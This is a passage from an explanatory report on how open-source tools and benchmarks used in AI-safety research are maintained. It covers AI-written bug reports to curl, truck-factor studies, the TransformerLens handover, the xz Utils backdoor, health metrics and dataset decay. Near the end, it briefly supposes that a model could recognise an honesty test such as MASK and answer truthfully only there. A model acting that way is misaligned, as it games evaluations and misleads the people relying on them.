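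The organisation that runs Inspect Evals has also changed. While Arcadia still ran it, Jay Bailey, who led the technical side, wrote in a forum comment that a restructure was under way and its outcome was uncertain. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, now maintains the collection. It also publishes a template with the quality checklist that the maintainers used to enforce, so authors can check their own work before registering it. The move doesn't reduce the number of issues, and users now depend on Generality Labs to answer them and find the money for repairs.

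### Fault reports and code written with AI

AI tools have made requests much quicker to produce, so each user can send more of them. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written regularly about the reports it receives of possible security flaws.

In 2025 the problem was false reports. curl offered rewards for finding flaws, and people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, some in functions that did not exist either. LWN, a Linux news site, describes several defences Stenberg tried. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl closed the reward scheme at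 the start of February 2026.

The false reports then largely stopped, but the workload grew. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl was receiving reports in spring 2026 at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, he compared the 18 reports that arrived on one day in May with two months' worth in 2024, or about one report every three days. By late May 2026, curl was getting more than one a day (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026).

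Better vulnerability reports take maintainers longer to assess. A maintainer needs only minutes to close a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to reproduce a plausible fault and decide whether an attacker could exploit it. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that this takes hours to days per report, while the fix itself is usually quick. At one report a day and four hours each, assessment alone would take 120 hours a month, about three-quarters of a full-time job. About five of those 30 reports would be real vulnerabilities. Many of the rest would describe ordinary bugs or be duplicates from people running the same tools on the same code.

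Some opponents of AI have told Stenberg to ignore these reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) answers that a real flaw endangers users no matter how someone found it, and that a few curl developers also sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. That leaves working longer hours as the main way to cope. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had, for the first time, told him she was concerned about it.

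In October, the curl project received about ten vulnerability reports a day over a weekend and the following days. It responded by asking people, from 26 October, to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues. It keeps only the more serious ones private until it has a fix. More than 90% of past submissions fell below the "high" level, so this moves most of the work into the open. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports, and says that all the key maintainers feel overloaded. The drawback for users is that attackers can also read about a minor flaw before the fix is released.

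Pull requests have improved less than fault reports. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg describes a steep rise in code made partly with AI, often submitted with long generated explanations by people who don't seem to understand their own changes. curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey, which found that poor AI-made submissions hit large projects hardest and that maintainers of those projects now rank burnout as their top concern.

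Inspect Evals first tried to manage AI-written code through rules of conduct. In mid-2026 it encouraged contributors to use coding agents, provided that a person reviewed and tested the code before submitting it. It also asked contributors to write their own replies to maintainers' comments. Such rules make contributors do the first round of checking, but maintainers can't easily tell whether anyone has followed them, as curl found with its declarations. Approval in advance is easier to enforce because a new account can't submit anything until it is approved. That would be a good reason for the November rule, although the maintainers have not said that they introduced it because of AI-written code.

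AI developers have begun to send fault reports themselves. In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in a free scanning service from Anthropic, and on 5 November it sent one automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all but one of them rated low. Stenberg (2026) reasons in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that other people would otherwise have found and reported these faults separately. Each came with a way to reproduce it and many with a suggested fix, so they may take maintainers less time to handle than 45 reports from strangers would. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which nobody at curl had analysed by 18 November.

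It's unclear how long the flood of reports will last. In a comment on *High-Quality Chaos*, a developer of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic among servers, said that the tools were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old. The developer expected fewer reports once the backlog was gone. Stenberg is less sure, because the tools keep improving and developers introduce new flaws as they fix old ones. Inspect Evals has less reason to expect a lull, since its dependencies will keep changing.

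## Dependence on one or two maintainers

curl's overloaded maintainers can at least cover for one another. In many projects one person knows most of the code, and if that person stops, nobody is ready to take over the repairs. The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project without anyone who knows it. The name comes from the question of how many of them a truck would have to hit.

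People worried about relying on one or two maintainers before the problem had a name. In 1994, an employee of a US government standards institute posted a made-up report of Guido van Rossum's death on the mailing list of Python, the programming language van Rossum created. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on one man.

### Measuring the truck factor

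Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate the number from a project's history, which records who changed each file. For every file, they give each developer a score:

3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + E)

F is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for anyone else. D is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and E is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as a main author if their score is at least 3.293 and above 75% of the highest score for that file, so a file can have more than one main author.

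The algorithm then removes the developer who is a main author of the most files and checks how many files still have a main author. It keeps removing developers until fewer than half the files have one. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

Suppose a project has ten files. A is the main author of six, B of three and C of one. Removing A leaves only four files with a main author, which is less than half, so the algorithm stops and the truck factor is 1. B and C remain, but neither knows A's six files well. If the split were four, three and three, six files would still have a main author after A left. A second departure would bring the number below half, so the truck factor would be 2.

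Among 133 popular projects on GitHub, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and another 31% had a truck factor of 2. Linux had the highest, at 57, even without the code for particular devices.

The truck factor depends heavily on which files one counts. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, has thousands of short installation recipes that users contributed. Its truck factor was 250 with the recipes and 2 without them. Inspect Evals is probably similar, because volunteers wrote many of its evaluations while a small staff maintains the code that the evaluations share. A truck factor computed over the whole collection could look reassuring even if only one or two people could repair the shared code.

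The score also lags when a file changes hands. Suppose developer A creates a file, makes five changes to it and leaves, and developer B takes over. Under the formula, B counts as a main author after five changes, but A also counts as one until B has made 19. Avelino and colleagues asked developers at 62 projects whether the algorithm had found the main developers. Developers at nine projects said no, six of them because other people were now in charge.

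Developers disagreed more about whether losing these people would put their project in trouble. Those from 24 projects said it would, those from six partly agreed, and those from 27 said it would not. Most of the last group expected somebody else to take over.

### After the main developers leave

In one study of popular open-source projects that lost their main developers, new ones took over less than half the time. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, computed truck factors year by year for 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They counted a project as abandoned if every developer in its truck factor had made their last change at least a year before the most recent change by anybody. This had happened to 315 projects, or 16%. Of these, 128 recovered, meaning that at least one new person learned enough of the code to enter the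 truck factor.

"Abandoned" is a strong word for projects that lost their main developers. Those that never recovered still received a median of 126 changes after the developers left, from people who each knew only a small part of the code. Some of the departures may also have been long breaks, since 18% of the main developers had at some point returned after more than a year without making a change.

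Other features of the method make 16% look too low. If all work stops when a project's only developer leaves, the last change is that developer's own, so the project doesn't meet the definition. The researchers also left out projects whose descriptions said they were unmaintained.

*Myth* (2024) objects that 2,000 projects are too few to show how common abandonment is across open source. With that many projects, however, random sampling error on a share of 16% would be less than two percentage points. The bigger problem is that the sample contains only popular projects. A specialised research library has fewer users who could rescue it, so its chance of being rescued may well be lower than 41%.

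In 86% of recoveries, only one new developer entered the truck factor, so many of these projects remained as fragile as before. 64% of the recoveries happened in the first year and 23% in the second. In 52% of recoveries, the new main developers had all contributed to the project before the previous ones left, and in 41% they were all newcomers.

Having many contributors did not protect a project. The projects that recovered had a median of 32 developers when they lost their main developers, compared with 47 for those that did not recover. They were also younger, at three years compared with four. Avelino and colleagues suggest that some of the older projects were finished, but when they read the descriptions of the 187 that did not recover, they found only one described as complete.

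They also wrote to the developers who had rescued projects, and 33 replied. About half had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The most common help, mentioned by 12 people, was having friendly and active owners or members. Seven said lack of time had been a barrier, five had trouble getting access to the main repository, and four struggled with the need to keep existing users' code working.

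The survey covered only people who succeeded, not those who tried and gave up, so it can't show that the failed projects had less friendly owners. The point about access needs less statistical support, because someone without permission to accept changes can only start a fork and persuade users to move to it. In several of these cases, the person who could have granted permission was absent.

Respondents to the 2016 survey most often suggested documentation as a way to limit the damage when a maintainer leaves, with 36 mentions compared with 15 for an active community and ten for automated tests. Most of this is opinion, but one developer, from the Homebrew extension Homebrew Cask, described an actual departure. The developer reported that the project's main author had left without causing trouble, and credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers.

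### TransformerLens from 2022 to 2026

TransformerLens has changed maintainers twice without a long gap. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022 and modelled its interface on Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers used internally. He now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to his Manifund donor profile, *Neel Nanda*. Bryce Meyer took over maintaining TransformerLens and depended on grants for that work.

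In summer 2025 Meyer asked for money to continue. The application, Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, requested $10,000 for two months of Meyer's time and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor Meyer was mentoring. If donors gave the full $30,000 goal, Meyer could manage the library for the rest of the year. A supporter commented that more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from METR, Apollo Research and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

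Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists three grants for this application: $13,000 from Nanda and $3,000 from Ryan Kidd in July 2025, and $2,000 from Austin Chen in August. Nanda's grant covered exactly the two months and Fabian's share. Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. The $18,000 total was well short of the goal, but Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded through the end of the year.

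Much of that work went into a redesign to make the library easier to maintain. In earlier versions of TransformerLens, somebody had to translate each new model design, or architecture, into the library's own implementation of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and then check that the translation gave the same outputs as the original. This let researchers use the same analysis code on every model, but each translation took a lot of work and could introduce errors, and requests for new models piled up.

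Version 3.0 runs the model with Hugging Face's unmodified code and adds a layer around it called TransformerBridge. Each architecture needs an adapter, which is code that records which part of the model does what. For example, the attention component in the first layer is `transformer.h.0.attn` in Hugging Face's GPT-2 code and `model.layers.0.self_attn` in its Llama code. The adapters match both to one standard name and attach "hooks" there, which let a researcher's program read or change the activations.

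One adapter serves every model with the same architecture. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, an average of nearly 190 models per adapter. Version 2 supported about 200 models, according to Meyer. An automated suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model, so a maintainer has less to check by hand.

The new design also reduces how much a contributor has to know. Larson wants outsiders to be able to write adapters without understanding the rest of the bridge, and is building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write first drafts. But the design makes TransformerLens more dependent on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face reorganises its code for a model, the adapter may stop matching, and somebody at TransformerLens has to fix it. The maintainers still have to support the old interface until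 the next major version, when they intend to remove it.

Meyer needed to step back before finishing the release, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson, a software engineer with ten years' experience, had worked with Meyer on several projects in a previous job and first heard about TransformerLens from him. Larson had followed the redesign since summer 2025 and started contributing that autumn. Meyer continued to help, and version 3.0 came out on 17 April.

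Larson doesn't explain why Meyer stepped back. The plan in the 2025 application ran only to the end of that year, so money may have played a part, but other reasons are equally possible. Funding for routine upkeep may not have become easier to find. EA Funds, a charity that makes grants for AI safety, has closed its Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with one that mainly supports early-stage work, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Applicants could perhaps present a redesign to the new fund as a new project, but it would be harder to present a year of bug fixes for an established library that way.

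Larson was an earlier contributor, the most common kind of rescuer in the 2019 study, but stepped in before the library needed rescuing. Much of this was luck, since Meyer happened to have a former colleague with the right skills and enough interest. The library still relies on very few people. Larson's announcement promised a lot for one primary maintainer: quick fixes, a review of all the remaining pull requests, a user survey and a personal conversation with anyone who wanted one.

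### xz Utils and how to hand over safely

Unlike Meyer, Lasse Collin did not know the person taking over his project. He had maintained xz Utils almost alone for years. It is a set of free tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. These accounts had no known history elsewhere and were probably fake. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by spring 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

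In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor, hidden code that lets an attacker into a system. On some Linux systems the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz, so anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on those machines. Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the release files that people downloaded but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

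Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

An attack this patient is rare, and it isn't a reason for maintainers to turn strangers away. Newcomers alone were responsible for 41% of the recoveries in the 2019 study. At first, an honest newcomer looks just like Jia Tan, because both send good fixes and offer to take on more work. Two years of good fixes are evidence of skill but can't rule out bad intentions, so a safe handover shouldn't depend on judging a volunteer's character correctly.

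It helps to hand over powers in stages. A newcomer can start by reviewing other people's changes, then get permission to accept them, and finally get permission to publish releases. Even then, a second person should approve each release. A project with a truck factor of 1 has no such person, but an organisation that relies on the tool could lend an engineer for a few hours per release. For TransformerLens, that organisation might be a research group whose code depends on it.

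Building releases automatically from the public repository removes one of the places where Jia Tan hid malicious code, because users then install the same code that reviewers can read. TransformerLens has an automated release process like this. Such a process would not have exposed the malicious code disguised as test data, though, and a maintainer with full control can change the process itself. A malicious release of TransformerLens could steal the Hugging Face access tokens that researchers give it to load some restricted models. It could also alter the activations slightly and spoil experiments without anyone noticing.

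A project can also have too few people with access, as the rescuers found when they could not reach an absent owner. At least two trusted people should therefore have access to the repository, the account for publishing releases, and the website. Each additional person with access gives attackers another account to steal, so the project should keep the number small and remove access for people who have left.

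Collin made his decision while he was unwell and under pressure from several accounts. A maintainer who starts looking for a successor before becoming exhausted has time to work alongside candidates and is freer to turn one down. If nobody suitable appears, announcing that the project no longer accepts changes is safer than giving control to whoever asks most insistently. Users can then stay on the last version they trust or organise a fork.

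Training a successor also takes hours that a maintainer on a short grant could spend on repairs. Donors can pay for those hours, as the $3,000 for Meyer's mentee did on a small scale. But Larson, not Fabian, became primary maintainer seven months later, which is a good reason to train more than one person.

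## Measuring whether a tool is still maintained

A donor who wants to pay for a successor's training first has to find out which tools need a successor. Researchers choosing a library have much the same problem. Both usually start with the project's GitHub page, where most of the development record is public.

### What a repository shows

Developers save their work as commits, which are changes to the code labelled with a date and an author. The list of commits shows when someone last worked on a project, how often people work on it and how many contribute. The issues and pull requests show how many requests arrive, how soon someone answers and how many are still open. Release dates show when users last received any of this work. GitHub also counts stars, which are public bookmarks, and lets owners archive a repository, which makes it read-only.

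A tool's public repository doesn't show much of what a user wants to know. A company may run the tool every day on its own machines, or repair a private copy, without telling anyone. Repository activity also doesn't show whether the tool's results are correct. An evaluation that gives wrong scores after a dependency update can have the same recent commits and quick replies as one that works.

A lack of recent commits is also ambiguous. If the last commit was eight months ago, the library may be finished, or its only maintainer may have left. Researchers who study large numbers of projects can't ask every owner, so they usually pick a cutoff and count every project with less activity than that as inactive.

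### A study of 28 robustness tools

The closest evidence for alignment tools comes from software that tests whether machine-learning models still work when somebody disturbs or manipulates their inputs. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied 28 such tools. Eleven came from an earlier comparison. To find more, they searched GitHub for 43 terms taken from those tools' descriptions and code, keeping at most the first ten results for each term. This produced 334 new candidates. They kept 17 and discarded the rest, which included tutorials, duplicates and code that only reproduced a single paper.

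A tool counted as active if its main branch had at least one commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one, PromptBench, was archived.

CleverHans, a library for attacking models with misleading inputs, was among the inactive tools. It had 6,402 stars, more than any other tool in the study, and 221 of them dated from 2025, although its last commit was in 2023. Projects accumulate stars and seldom lose them, so a star count mostly measures past attention. CleverHans may still run for some users, and Owotogbe and colleagues note that an inactive tool isn't necessarily unusable or abandoned.

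The count of five depends heavily on the cutoff. According to the study's list of last commits, six of the 22 inactive tools had received a commit in 2025. Moving the cutoff back to the start of that year would have raised the count to 11.

The study also compared the active and inactive tools on 12 measures taken over two years. Six differed clearly, including the number of commits, contributors and closed pull requests. The researchers had used commits to sort the tools into the two groups, which makes these differences less informative. The number of forks did not differ significantly.

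### Estimating how long tools stay active

A typical lifespan is hard to calculate because nobody knows when the five active tools will stop being maintained. Leaving them out would make lifespans look too short, and so would treating them as if they had stopped on the day of the count. The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids both errors by including each tool only for the period in which it was observed. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

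Suppose a researcher follows ten tools from their first commits. Two lapse, so the estimated chance of surviving that long is 8/10, or 0.8. One of the remaining eight then leaves observation, because the study ends while that tool is still young and active. That leaves seven. When one of those lapses, six out of seven have survived that point, and the estimate becomes

0.8 × 6/7 = 0.69.

Counting the tool that left as a failure would have given 0.6, and counting it as a survivor 0.7. In general, if dᵢ tools lapse at age tᵢ when nᵢ are still under observation, the chance of lasting beyond age t is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every tᵢ up to t. The median lifespan is the age at which this product first falls to 0.5 or below.

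The method assumes that tools no longer under observation lapse at the same rate as the rest. In this study, a tool left observation only if it was still active when the data ended. This seems harmless unless newer tools lapse at a different rate from those that started in 2017.

Owotogbe and colleagues applied the method to the 27 tools that were not archived. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. An estimated 92% of tools were still active after one year and 30% after five. Excluding the archived PromptBench probably raised these figures slightly, because archiving is one of the clearest signs that a project has ended.

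The same paper also gives lower figures, with 86% active after one year, 47% after three and 26% after five, and a median of 2.89 years. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days. Most likely, the lower figures measure activity up to the last commit, and the higher ones up to 180 days later, when the tool first meets the definition of inactive.

The 180-day rule affects the one-year figure most. A tool whose author stopped for good after seven months still counts as "active" at one year, so the 92% mainly shows that few authors stop within the first six months. The five-year figure is uncertain because few of the 27 tools had been observed for that long. The repository searches also ranked results by stars, so they probably missed obscure tools with shorter lives.

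*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of tools that detect or reduce bias in machine-learning models, found that 53% of these projects became inactive within their first three years. The paper variously gives the number of tools as 50, 61 and 62. The share of robustness tools inactive at that age is similar, at a little under half in one set of estimates and 53% in the other.

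The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two studies measured different things. Mim and colleagues sorted the fairness tools using a statistical model trained on 1,003 repositories that other researchers had labelled. In those labels, "inactive" usually meant that the maintainers had declared the project unmaintained and that little had happened in it for two years. Mim and colleagues measured lifespan from the first commit to the last. By that measure, a two-year-old tool that is still growing has the same lifespan as one abandoned after two years, unless the analyst separates them.

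The studies also give different impressions of academic software. Mim and colleagues found the most consistent activity in projects from industry and other non-academic organisations. Three of the five active robustness tools were academic, though five is too few to say much about either group.

### Projects that go quiet and come back

Malviya Thakur and colleagues, whose work on paused scientific software came up earlier, tested how much the choice of cutoff matters. They used a catalogue in which 18,030 projects had sufficiently complete commit dates. All 18,030 counted as abandoned when the cutoff was one month without a commit, and 8,010 did when it was 36 months.

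The one-month rule is a somewhat unfair example, since every project in the set counted as abandoned under it. Six months is a common choice, and the catalogue's creators had counted 11,631 abandoned projects that way. Lengthening the threshold from six months to 36 still removes almost a third of them. The count also depends on when it is made. When the researchers applied the six-month rule again seven or eight weeks later, they got 12,570, or 939 more.

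Of those 12,570 projects, 2,984 (nearly a quarter) had commits after the date on which they had supposedly stopped. But student coders who reviewed a sample of 750 found that about 13% had never really paused.

The coders also read commit messages, issues and project descriptions, but could not tell why work had stopped in 52.5% of the 649 projects with a gap in work. Some of this was due to the coders themselves, because excluding 14 who chose "unclear" unusually often lowers the share to 42.2%. Even so, if a person reading the whole record often can't tell a finished project from an abandoned one, a program that counts commits is very unlikely to.

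New commits don't prove that a project has recovered. In 72 projects the revival consisted of five commits or fewer, and in another 14, bots (programs that make routine changes automatically) made all the commits. These 86 projects make up 11.5% of the sample. About 28% of the projects recovered and kept going, while 32% recovered and then declined again.

Projects that kept going had paused for a median of three months, compared with nine months for those that did not recover. But 36 projects came back after gaps of more than a year and were still active in April 2025. The researchers defined this group partly by its lasting recovery, so it shows that late returns happen, but not how common they are. The sample also leans towards well-known software, with a median of 170 stars, compared with 9 for the abandoned projects in the catalogue.

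Six months without activity is therefore weak evidence that the maintainers have left, though it is a good reason for a user to contact them. Maintainers could make such inquiries unnecessary by stating on the project page whether the tool is finished, whether they will still fix it when a dependency breaks it, and whether they are looking for a successor.

### Health metrics and combined scores

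CHAOSS is an open-source project that defines standard measures of other projects' health. Its *Starter Project Health Metrics Model* recommends four for beginners. Two are the time until a person first responds to an issue or pull request, and the number of pull requests closed in a period compared with the number open. FOSSlife's *4 Key Metrics for Measuring the Health of Your Open Source Project* lists the other two as how often the project publishes releases and data on its contributors. Dawn Foster, who created the model, warns that popularity offers little insight into health. CHAOSS also cautions that not every metric suits every project.

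These measures worked better when an issue meant that a person had taken the time to describe a problem. Nesbitt (2026) argues in *CHAOSS metrics in 2026* that this no longer holds, because AI tools now write issues and pull requests. CHAOSS originally treated a falling share of accepted pull requests as a sign that a project was becoming less welcoming. But if a project receives a lot of careless AI-generated code, a falling share may mean that the maintainers are reviewing it properly, and a high share may mean that they have given up on careful review. Quick replies are also less informative, because a bot can greet every newcomer within seconds. In *Project Health Measurement*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running large computer systems, therefore advises projects to count a first response only if it comes from a person.

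A change of policy can also affect these numbers. Inspect Evals now accepts pull requests only from approved contributors, so the numbers of contributors and pull requests would likely fall even if the maintainers were working as hard as before.

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation, automates this kind of inspection. It runs checks on a repository, scores each from 0 to 10 and combines the results into an overall score. One check is based on whether the owner has archived the project and on commits and issue activity over the previous 90 days. Most of the others concern security habits, such as having a second person review changes and protecting the main branch. Those habits would matter in an attack like the one on xz Utils, but a project that has them can get a high overall score despite a low score for maintenance. A finished library that needs no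 changes can also score badly on the 90-day check.

In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty (2026) developed a score specifically for maintenance and tested it on 11,047 packages from Debian, a Linux distribution. They wanted to fix a flaw in "version lag", the distance between the version a user has installed and the newest one. An abandoned package never falls behind on this measure, because its developers never publish anything newer.

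MALTA gives 55% of the weight to development activity, 35% to how maintainers handle pull requests and 10% to stars, forks, watchers, open issues and archived status. The activity part is

min(1, recent commit rate / earlier commit rate) × e^(−d/180),

where d is the number of days since the last substantial commit. The recent rate covers 18 months and the earlier one the 24 months before that.

Take a library that used to receive two commits a month, has averaged one a month over the past 18 months, and had its last commit 90 days ago. Its activity score is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or 0.30. If it scores 0.5 on each of the other two parts, which is about average for the Debian packages, its total is

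0.55 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.39.

On MALTA's scale, 39 out of 100 means "probable abandonment". That seems harsh for a library that somebody changed only three months ago.

Panter and Eisty measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen active package scores higher than a randomly chosen declining one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. MALTA reached 0.783, but the activity part alone reached 0.803. When they tested whether the score could pick out archived repositories, with the archived status hidden from the formula, MALTA reached 0.686 and activity alone 0.743. In both tests, adding pull requests and popularity made the score less accurate. One reason may be that 44% of the packages had received no pull requests during the 18 months, so the pull request part had no data for them.

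The study's main result is that 62.2% of packages that looked low-risk by version lag were high-risk under MALTA. This is good evidence against relying on version lag, but it doesn't mean all those packages are in trouble. With archived status hidden, the formula also put 55% of the non-archived packages in the high-risk group, and many of them may simply be finished.

### Forecasting which projects will last

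The scores above describe a project's recent past, but *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (Ashok, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict its future. Its data cover projects from the incubators of three software foundations (Apache, Eclipse and OSGeo), where a project eventually "graduates" or retires, and 21 GitHub projects that earlier researchers had labelled successful or unsuccessful.

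For each month of a project's early life, they calculated 13 features describing who replied to whom and who worked on the same files. The features leave out a project's written rules, which may also matter. They then trained three kinds of neural network to predict the outcome, and the table shows the best F1 score of the three. False alarms and misses both lower an F1 score, and perfect predictions score 100%. Most projects in each foundation graduated, so the last column gives the approximate score for always predicting graduation, calculated from the numbers of projects.

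| Trained on | Tested on | Best F1 score | Always predicting the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | Apache | 96% | 69% |
| Eclipse | Eclipse | 90% | 83% |
| Eclipse | Apache | 74% | 69% |
| Apache | Eclipse | 71% | 83% |
| GitHub | Eclipse | 57% | 83% |
| Apache | GitHub | 94% | 66% |

The Apache result is impressive, but at Eclipse, where 142 of 161 projects graduated, the model beats always guessing graduation by only seven points. Forecasts often got much worse when Ashok and colleagues applied a model to a different foundation, with scores from 51% to 87% depending on the pair of foundations and the network. An Apache model applied to Eclipse did worse than always guessing graduation. The weakest of the three networks trained on GitHub projects scored 37% at Eclipse.

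The Apache models predicted the GitHub outcomes well, but this is limited evidence that they would work for alignment tools, many of which are also hosted on GitHub outside any foundation. Only five of the 21 GitHub projects were successes, and choosing the best of three networks after seeing the results makes the score look better than it should. OSGeo had only 20 projects. The models also predict whether a foundation will graduate a project, which is different from whether anyone will still maintain it five years later.

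One feature, the number of people who took part in a project's discussions two months in a row, was useful in all four settings. It is easy to calculate without a neural network, and it fits the earlier evidence that having many contributors doesn't protect a project if few of them stay.

### Five measures for an alignment tool

A user or donor can learn more from a few separate measures than from one combined score. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library for attacking and defending machine-learning models, is a good test case because Owotogbe and colleagues published detailed figures for it. IBM contributed ART to a branch of the Linux Foundation in 2020. The library had by far the most activity of the five active robustness tools.

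One measure is the time since a person last made a substantial change. ART passes because it had a commit within the 180 days before 21 January 2026. This is the easiest measure to fake. If a funder checks for six months without commits, a project could pass by correcting a spelling mistake every five months. For an alignment tool, it would be better to measure how long the maintainers take to publish a working release after a major dependency changes or an important new model comes out, because a lack of commits does no harm until something around the tool changes. Maintainers could still announce support that they have barely tested, so users should look for the test results.

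One measure is how many people know the code now. ART lists 109 contributors, but that is a total since 2017 and can't fall when people leave. The truck factor is more useful, especially together with the number of people active in both of the last two months. Both measures can mislead when AI agents write much of the code, because the commits may carry the name of someone who has never read it closely.

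The average time to close an issue can be misleading about whether a tool is maintained. ART, an active tool, averaged 173 days across 903 closed issues, while CleverHans averaged 80 despite having been inactive for more than two years. The average counts only closed issues, so a project looks slower if it works through its old issues than if it ignores them. ASTRA-RL, also active, averaged about an hour, but it had closed only one issue. The median time to a first reply from a person is fairer if unanswered issues count too, though projects can still improve it with quick replies that solve nothing.

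**The share of last year's pull requests that are still open** is the measure on which ART looks weakest. The study's records contain 340 ART pull requests from 2021, of which 44 (13%) were still open in January 2026. They contain only 108 from 2024, of which 48 (44%) were still open. The older requests had more time to get an answer, but a year is long enough for most decisions. ART gained about as many stars in 2024 as in 2021, so its popularity did not reflect this change. The records need checking, though. They show no merged pull requests for ART in any year, which is hard to believe of a library with so many contributors, and no pull requests at all for any tool in 2025. A project can also bring the share down to zero by closing every pull request unread.

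**The date on which somebody last reproduced a known result** may be the most important of the five measures for alignment research, since a tool can do well on the other four and still give wrong answers. The study has no such figure for ART, because GitHub doesn't record one. Inspect Evals and TransformerLens already have checks of this kind, so each release could list the reproduced result, the software and model versions, the number of samples and the date. Maintainers might choose a result that is easy to reproduce, so a group that depends on the tool should sometimes pick the result and run the test itself.

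## How shared datasets and benchmarks decay

Reproducing last year's score is a useful check, but it won't catch mistakes that were already in the questions or answer key. Datasets can also decay when nobody changes them, because models may learn the answers from the internet or a website that hosts some of the files may close.

### Wrong labels

Problems with a dataset's labels, the answers that a scoring program counts as correct, sometimes go unnoticed for years after its release. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009, had 2,832 categories for people. A later review found 1,593 of them potentially offensive. It judged only 158 of the other 1,239 to be visual, meaning that a picture could show whether the label applied (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, 2021). About 94% of the categories therefore failed one test or the other.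 In 2019 ImageNet's creators removed more than 600,000 images in the offensive categories.

Wrong labels also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 50 answers in a 1,000-question key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. These errors hardly affect a comparison between models at 40% and 60%, but they matter a lot above 90%, where many of the remaining "mistakes" may be errors in the key. A score of 98% would be suspicious because the model would have to match some of the key's wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes or by having had access to the key.

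Users of Inspect Evals have run into bad data too. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact collected feedback from eight staff members at UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The problems it lists include faulty data behind some evaluations. A recent example is SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. Users also ran their own quality checks because they did not fully trust the implementations, so several groups may be finding the same errors separately.

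### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Contamination, where test items get into a model's training data, is hard to avoid when developers train on text from all over the web. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study that found up to 14.4% of the test examples for various language tasks word for word in C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. A study of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of small images, found that up to 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set.

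A simple formula gives the largest effect this could have. If a model would get a share a of new questions right, and always gets leaked questions right, then with a share c of the test leaked it will score

a + c × (1 − a).

For a = 0.6 and c = 0.144, the result is 0.66, a gain of about six percentage points. The real gain could be much smaller, since a model doesn't memorise all of its training data and 14.4% was the highest figure among the tasks.

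For safety tests, the formula may miss the more serious problem. A model trained on text about an honesty test such as MASK might recognise the test and answer truthfully there without being more truthful elsewhere. Its score would then be misleading even if it had memorised none of the answers.

One defence is to keep replacing the questions, as LiveBench does, according to Inspect Evals' list of evaluations. Another is to keep the questions private. But a corrected test only helps if people use it. The researchers who found the CIFAR duplicates published a version that replaced them with new images, and many others kept using the original.

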